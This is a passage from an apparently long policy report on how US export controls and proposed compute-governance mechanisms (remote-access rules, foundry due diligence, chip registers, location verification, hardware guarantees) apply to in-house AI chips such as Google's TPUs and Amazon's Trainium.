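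Trainium3 meets the new policy's performance criteria but may not meet its availability requirement. The rule's summary limits the policy to chips that were "commercially available in the United States" when BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026. By then, Amazon was renting out Trainium3 but not selling it. BIS does not define the phrase, and the amended regulation omits it, so it is unclear whether rental is enough.

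A cap on volume is a bigger obstacle. For each product, the total TPP that an exporter sends to China may not exceed half the total it has shipped to customers in the United States for use in that country. If Amazon had sold 100,000 Trainium3 chips to US customers, it could apply to export up to 50,000 to China. If it has put every chip in its own data centres, it could export none, unless BIS treats Amazon as the customer of the firms that supply the chips. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its cloud by the end of 2027, which would give it sales to count towards the cap.

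The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any US order or take foundry capacity from US users, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Those conditions are hard to meet while TSMC is short of capacity. Chips that go to China directly from Taiwan still face the presumption of refusal. Baker McKenzie (2026) connects these rules to a 25 percent tariff that President Trump imposed the same day. The tariff applies to chips that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, which gives the government its share of the revenue.

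### Rental abroad

For years, a Chinese company could remotely rent chips in Malaysia that no one could legally ship to China. BIS advised in 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended most of that freedom on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total:

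Ironwood: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,912 = 325.1, so 326 chips exceed it.

Trainium3: 12,000,000 ÷ 20,136 = 595.9, so 596 chips exceed it.

It takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips to reach the threshold of 12 million TPP. A full Ironwood pod of 9,216 chips has 28 times that much. Still, a Chinese company can rent up to the threshold without a licence, which gives it 1.5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. At an assumed 40 percent utilisation, that comes to about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. This is somewhat more than the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek needed to train its V3 model in 2024, though frontier models now take far more.

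The most important part of the rule for in-house chips covers changes of use. Suppose Google has run 1,000 Ironwoods in Frankfurt for its own services and then starts renting them to a Chinese AI developer. Google now needs a licence, even though it still owns the chips and they stay in the same racks. Morrison Foerster notes that the control applies even if the current holder had no part in the original export. Operators cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites, because BIS counts data centres that share workloads as one system. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt.

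The political impetus for the rule came from merchant chips. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, after reports about his relationship with an associate at the Chinese company Megaspeed. The associate reportedly helped broker $12 billion of Nvidia chip deals, and some of those chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is an unusual origin. Because they wrote it in terms of TPP, it applies equally to Nvidia's chips and TPUs.

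Chinese companies reacted at once. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), a reposted commentary, relays a report that the AI developer Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease of Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia. It also cites an estimate that Chinese companies could use about a million H100-equivalents remotely, three-quarters of them in South-East Asia. If that is right, the rule affects computing power equal to about 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025.

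The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays at Z.AI and DeepSeek partly to the rule and partly to new measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. The article appeared a week after the rule took effect, when existing rentals still had most of their 90 days left. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the same two pressures. It is too early to tell how much each contributed, or whether companies are short of chips or holding back because they expect a shortage.

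### Rental at home, and Congress

The November rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't apply when Amazon installs a Trainium3 in Indiana and rents it to a Chinese company over the internet. BIS's older position on cloud services still seems to cover that case, although other rules restrict dealings with military users and blacklisted companies. This gap matters more for in-house chips than for most others, because the hyperscalers that design them also own large US data centres.

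Closing the gap may require legislation. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring remote access under the export-control statute. Congress was also considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill but had not reached a decision by early December. A similar attempt failed a year earlier, when negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the previous defence bill. That act would have required chip companies to serve US buyers before exporting to China, which would have had little effect on a company that sells no chips.

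### Control at the foundry

A foundry makes what its customer orders and may not know how powerful the finished product will be. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die (a single piece of silicon) made by the foundry TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

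No export check on finished chips would have caught this, because TSMC shipped the product as one customer's custom order. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful.

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. Foundries must now presume that any logic chip they make with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted 3A090.a chip, whatever the customer says about its speed. The original rule gave them three ways to overcome the presumption:

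- The designer is on a BIS list of approved companies, or qualifies as "authorized" because it is based in Taiwan or certain partner countries and agrees to disclose details of its chips.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same count.

The first list of 33 approved designers included Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, as well as Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, so the rule barely hindered the large US in-house programmes. OpenAI was not on the list, but its design partner, Broadcom, was.

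Approval also reduces reporting. Foundries must tell BIS each quarter which chips they have sold for authorized designers, and how many, but not for approved designers. BIS therefore gets regular production figures for a Taiwanese start-up's AI chip but not, through these reports, for the TPU. Authorized status is temporary, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has extended the deadline to apply for approval to 31 December 2026.

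The November 2026 rule closed both transistor-count routes to designers located in China, Russia, other countries of concern or the five newly listed countries, and to designers whose ultimate parent is based in one of them (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). The rule is meant to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia from splitting an AI chip into dies that each stay below the limit. Small, legitimate designers in Singapore or Malaysia lose the routes too, and their Korean and Taiwanese suppliers may lose orders.

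### ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu

Chinese internet companies have the same reasons as Google to design their own chips, and they also have difficulty buying Nvidia's. Alibaba introduced the Zhenwu V900 in September 2026 and called it the most powerful AI chip in China. Baidu's Kunlun series began with a 14-nanometre chip from Samsung's foundry. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is one of Broadcom's XPU customers.

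None of the three can become an approved designer. BIS excludes companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent because they could come under pressure to give foundries false information. Since November, a foundry that uses US technology has needed a licence to make them even a 20-billion-transistor chip, if the process is advanced enough for the presumption to apply. TSMC can accept orders from a US design partner such as Broadcom, which is an approved designer, but Broadcom would still need a licence to deliver a 3A090.a chip to ByteDance in any country.

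That leaves Chinese designers with domestic foundries, above all SMIC. These foundries lack the most advanced lithography machines and cannot match TSMC's latest processes or volume. US controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory since December 2024, so a Chinese designer that finds a foundry may still be short of memory.

Chinese chips can nevertheless do some demanding work. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek ran the post-training of V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Each chip performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives the cluster about 12.5 million TPP, almost exactly what the November rule treats as significant. Post-training adjusts a model after its initial training and usually takes much less computing power, so the example does not show that Chinese foundries can replace the computing power that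 companies rented abroad. But it does mean that a rental cap of 12 million TPP limits the scale of companies' work more than it denies them any particular capability.

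## Do in-house chips make AI computing easier or harder to govern?

In-house chips are probably easier to find than merchant chips but harder to check. Most of them sit in a small number of very large data centres, and their owners rarely resell them. But the company that owns an in-house chip also controls its design and its firmware (the low-level code that runs it), so a government has fewer independent sources to ask about what the chip is doing.

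### Four properties of computing power

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and a few companies dominate its supply chain. Unlike a published algorithm, which anyone can copy, the same chip capacity can't serve two people at the same time.

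Their examples are mostly Nvidia GPUs and rented cloud computing. To see how the argument applies to in-house chips, suppose a company designs its own chips, installs 100,000 of them in a US data centre it owns, and trains its own models there. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, so the example uses the speed of an Ironwood TPU.

The data centre would be hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts each, before cooling. At that rate, the example company's chips would draw about 130 megawatts, which requires permits, a grid connection and buildings visible in satellite images. None of this depends on who designed the chips. But finding the building does not reveal which models the company trains there, whether it uses its own chips or GPUs.

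Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Governments rely on this when they tell a seller to refuse a sale or a cloud provider to close an account. The example company supplies its own chips and cloud computing, so no other firm can cut it off from the chips it has installed. A government can order the company to stop, or it can have the foundry and the memory makers withhold the next batch of chips.

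To quantify the company's computing power, a regulator multiplies the number of chips by their speed:

100,000 × 4,614 trillion ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

Over 90 days, that means the company could have used at most about 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations to train any model. This maximum is accurate only if the speed figure is. Google publishes Ironwood's speed because it rents the chip to customers. A company that uses its chips only internally doesn't have that reason to publish, and if it told the regulator half the true speed, the calculated maximum would be half what it should be. Outsiders couldn't check the figure by taking a chip apart, because they can't buy one.

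In-house chips have changed the supply chain most, by making chip design less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90 percent, but that figure excludes TPUs and Trainium, which are not GPUs. In-house chips supplied about a quarter of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025. Manufacturing is as concentrated as before. TSMC makes most of these chips too, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and the same three firms supply the memory.

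### A register without sales

Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register in which chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds a unique digital ID for each advanced chip. Such a register would record the first delivery of a TPU, because Broadcom sells TPUs to Google. It could miss the example company's chips if the company ordered them directly from the foundry and the register covered only sales of finished chips.

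Foundries and packaging companies could close that gap by reporting what they deliver, and Sastry and colleagues include both in their proposal. Tracking the chips after delivery is harder, because the company can move 20,000 of them from Ohio to Norway without a sale to report.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, avoids the problem by registering capacity. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, a limit that seven Ironwoods would exceed, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, even within a country, and broken or surplus chips would count as working until an international body had certified their destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise treats tracking existing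 chips and tracking the supply chain as separate tasks, and warns that both need work well before any agreement.

In-house chips should be easier to track in a register in one respect, because they change hands less often. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tells Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a merchant chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can intervene at each step. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though Feldgoise cautions that nobody knows the exact number. Chips that go straight from the factory to their designer's data centre should be smuggled less often, although Feldgoise doesn't make that comparison. But a missing in-house chip may be harder to detect, because it may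 appear only in its owner's inventory, while a missing merchant chip may show up as a mismatch between the seller's records and the buyer's.

### Reporting clusters and checking customers

A reporting rule can cover in-house chips if it applies to whoever has them. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second, combined with fast networking. It takes about 21,700 Ironwoods to reach that speed in 8-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 16-bit, so the example company would have had to report either way. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

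The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations per training run. The example company would pass that in about 15 hours, assuming 40 percent utilisation, but the regulator would learn of it from the company. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, without an independent technical way to check them.

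When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider bills by the chip-hour, so it has its own record of roughly how much computing the developer has used. Sastry and colleagues therefore propose that providers verify the identity of large customers and report heavy use. The example company has no customers to verify, and it keeps any internal billing records itself. The electricity supplier's meter readings would be the closest thing to an outside record.

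Ansari notes that cloud records do not cover computing on a developer's own premises. This gap exists because the developer owns the data centre, and it has little to do with who designed the chips. Meta trained its largest models on Nvidia hardware, and cloud records would not cover any of that training done in Meta's own data centres.

Customer checks may work better for in-house chips that a company rents out than for GPUs. Developers can currently get Trainium only through Amazon, so Amazon knows every outside user. A GPU customer can split its work among several clouds, which Ansari considers a major weakness of identity checks.

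### Where is the chip?

Some governance proposals build checks into the chip. The simplest verifies the chip's location by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Frankfurt gets the reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai would take at least 59 milliseconds.

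The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges that software-based location verification is feasible soon and fairly cheap. Ansari puts the cost at under $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers. CSET compared several methods and found that only signal timing and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. However, Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timing reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

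Location tracking already exists in some form for in-house chips. Google tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, according to two people cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Google therefore knows where its TPUs are, but a government has to decide whether to believe what Google tells it.

Timing alone does not solve that problem, because the check assumes that the secret key exists only in the chip. Nvidia puts such keys into its H100 GPUs during manufacture, so the buyer has no copy. The example company would install the keys itself, so it could keep copies and have a computer in Ohio respond in place of a chip in another country. This suggests that someone else, such as the packaging company, needs to create the keys for an in-house chip.

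The Chip Security Act, the main American proposal, would not cover the example company. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March 2026 version, which requires a security mechanism only for chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so chips that stay in Ohio are exempt. The Act covers chips by their export classification, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains, so it applies to powerful TPUs as well as GPUs. In November 2026 Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defence act.

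### What a guarantee needs

Location checks don't show what a chip computes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious mechanism, flexHEG, that would let a company prove facts about how it trained a model without revealing the model. It has two main parts.

A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so data and instructions have to pass through it. It could count operations, check the count against a rule and sign the result. The example company's 100,000 guarantee processors would combine their counts into a single signed statement, for instance that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone opens it, sensors trigger the deletion of the secret keys and, optionally, blow microscopic fuses that disable the AI chip. The guarantee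 processor could also block work that breaks the rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set those rules.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe four ways to add such functions.

| Method | Who has to do the work | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build it into the chip or circuit board | The chip's designer | Takes years and cannot help existing chips |
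| Fit it to finished hardware, for example as a new network card | Possibly an outside firm | Easier for an attacker to detach |
| Change the firmware of existing parts | Whoever holds the signing key for that part | Outsiders cannot easily check proprietary chips |
| Run software on the computers that manage the chips | Almost anyone | Can record use but cannot prevent other use |

Nvidia would build the first version of the guarantee for its GPUs and its customers would have to accept it, whereas a company with in-house chips would build the guarantee that constrains it. Installation might be quicker because the company controls the chip, the server and the building. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security barrier in its Nitro system, and Petrie and Aarne consider network cards a strong place for a guarantee processor. But the same control also gives the company ample opportunity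 to leave a way around the guarantee.

### Trusting firmware from the chip's owner

Many chips have a protection called secure boot, which lets them run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. It stops the owner of an Nvidia GPU from loading altered firmware, since the owner lacks Nvidia's signing key. The example company holds the signing key for its own chips and can sign any firmware it likes, so a regulator can't rely on secure boot to stop the company from running altered firmware. Secure boot still protects the company from hackers.

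Petrie and Aarne offer several remedies, though not specifically for in-house chips. The designers of the guarantee processor could publish its design, and inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The processor could accept only updates signed by several parties. A board could carry three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same checks and settle disagreements by a two-thirds vote. The example company would then have to corrupt two of its suppliers. In each case the AI chip itself can stay secret, because only the small processor that checks it has to be open.

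The memory makers could provide another independent component. Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory. Petrie and Aarne suggest that future memory with built-in processors could take snapshots of a model or recheck a sample of the calculations. The three memory makers could then supply a check for chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Memory with that much computing ability was still in development when Petrie and Aarne wrote.

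A regulator can also check compliance without relying on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Some use external devices, while others rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. At a company that designs its own chips and trains its own models, staff may be the only people outside management who know both what the chip can do and what it has been used to train.

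*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world to record traffic for later checks. The method does not depend on who made the chips, but it shows only what enters and leaves the building, and a training run can go on for weeks with data already inside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current that a processor draws, using one type of GPU, Nvidia's H200. An in-house chip would probably need its own measurements, and researchers would need the owner's permission to make them.

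### Ready for which chips?

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Physical inspection, power monitoring and cloud billing records are available now. Chip registers and software location checks are close to ready. Counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained and remote off-switches still need research. These last three are also among the mechanisms a treaty between rivals would need most.

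Estimates of the delay differ. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to add a guarantee to all leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If designers had started in April 2025, when the report came out, the process would finish between late 2028 and early 2033, after the report's own goal of deployment by 2027. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives shorter estimates of 2 to 5 years for new chips and 1 to 3 years for adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing ones.

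Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia's hardware. Ansari's examples of security features and operation counters on AI accelerators come from the H100, and Petrie and Aarne base their replacement times on Nvidia's chip generations. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites working prototypes of location checks on Nvidia chips. The feasibility of tracking is disputed even for Nvidia's chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to work with different types of accelerator but have yet to demonstrate this.

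A standard for on-chip governance once needed mainly Nvidia's cooperation, but now Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI would have to cooperate too, and each has its own firmware. This is probably the strongest reason to think that in-house chips make such governance harder. Design partners could reduce the work, since Broadcom could offer the same guarantee processor to Google, Meta and OpenAI, though Amazon would have to add one through Annapurna.

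The number of chip owners matters much more for inspections than the number of chip designers. A few hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors could visit their largest sites without waiting for a new chip. However, Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could give more power to the few companies and governments that already control the hardware, and that a regulator's files on their secret chips and training runs would attract spies.

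### Will chips remain a point of control?

All of these instruments assume that advanced AI will keep needing large numbers of scarce chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, enforcement gaps and a growing grey market have already weakened chip controls, and that no chokepoint will last because people will find a way round it. Ansari adds that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. One such project, INTELLECT-1, needed to synchronise its machines only once every 38 minutes. If that method scales up, a developer will no longer need a conspicuous 130-megawatt site.

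BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* argues that new training methods make compute governance harder but not obsolete. Developers still need chips for the experiments that lead to such methods and for running the finished model. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model is the usual counterexample, but DeepSeek's own leaders have said that a lack of computing power holds them back. The distributed models are also small, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 160 times as many parameters as the largest one Ansari mentions.

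The reply is convincing for the most advanced models, whose developers are still building larger data centres. It is weaker for abilities that already exist, because each year a developer can reproduce them with fewer chips, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. In-house chips do not change that trend, but they weaken Chatham House's argument about the grey market, because smugglers have little chance to buy a chip that its designer never sells. That protection will shrink if Amazon sells Trainium as planned.
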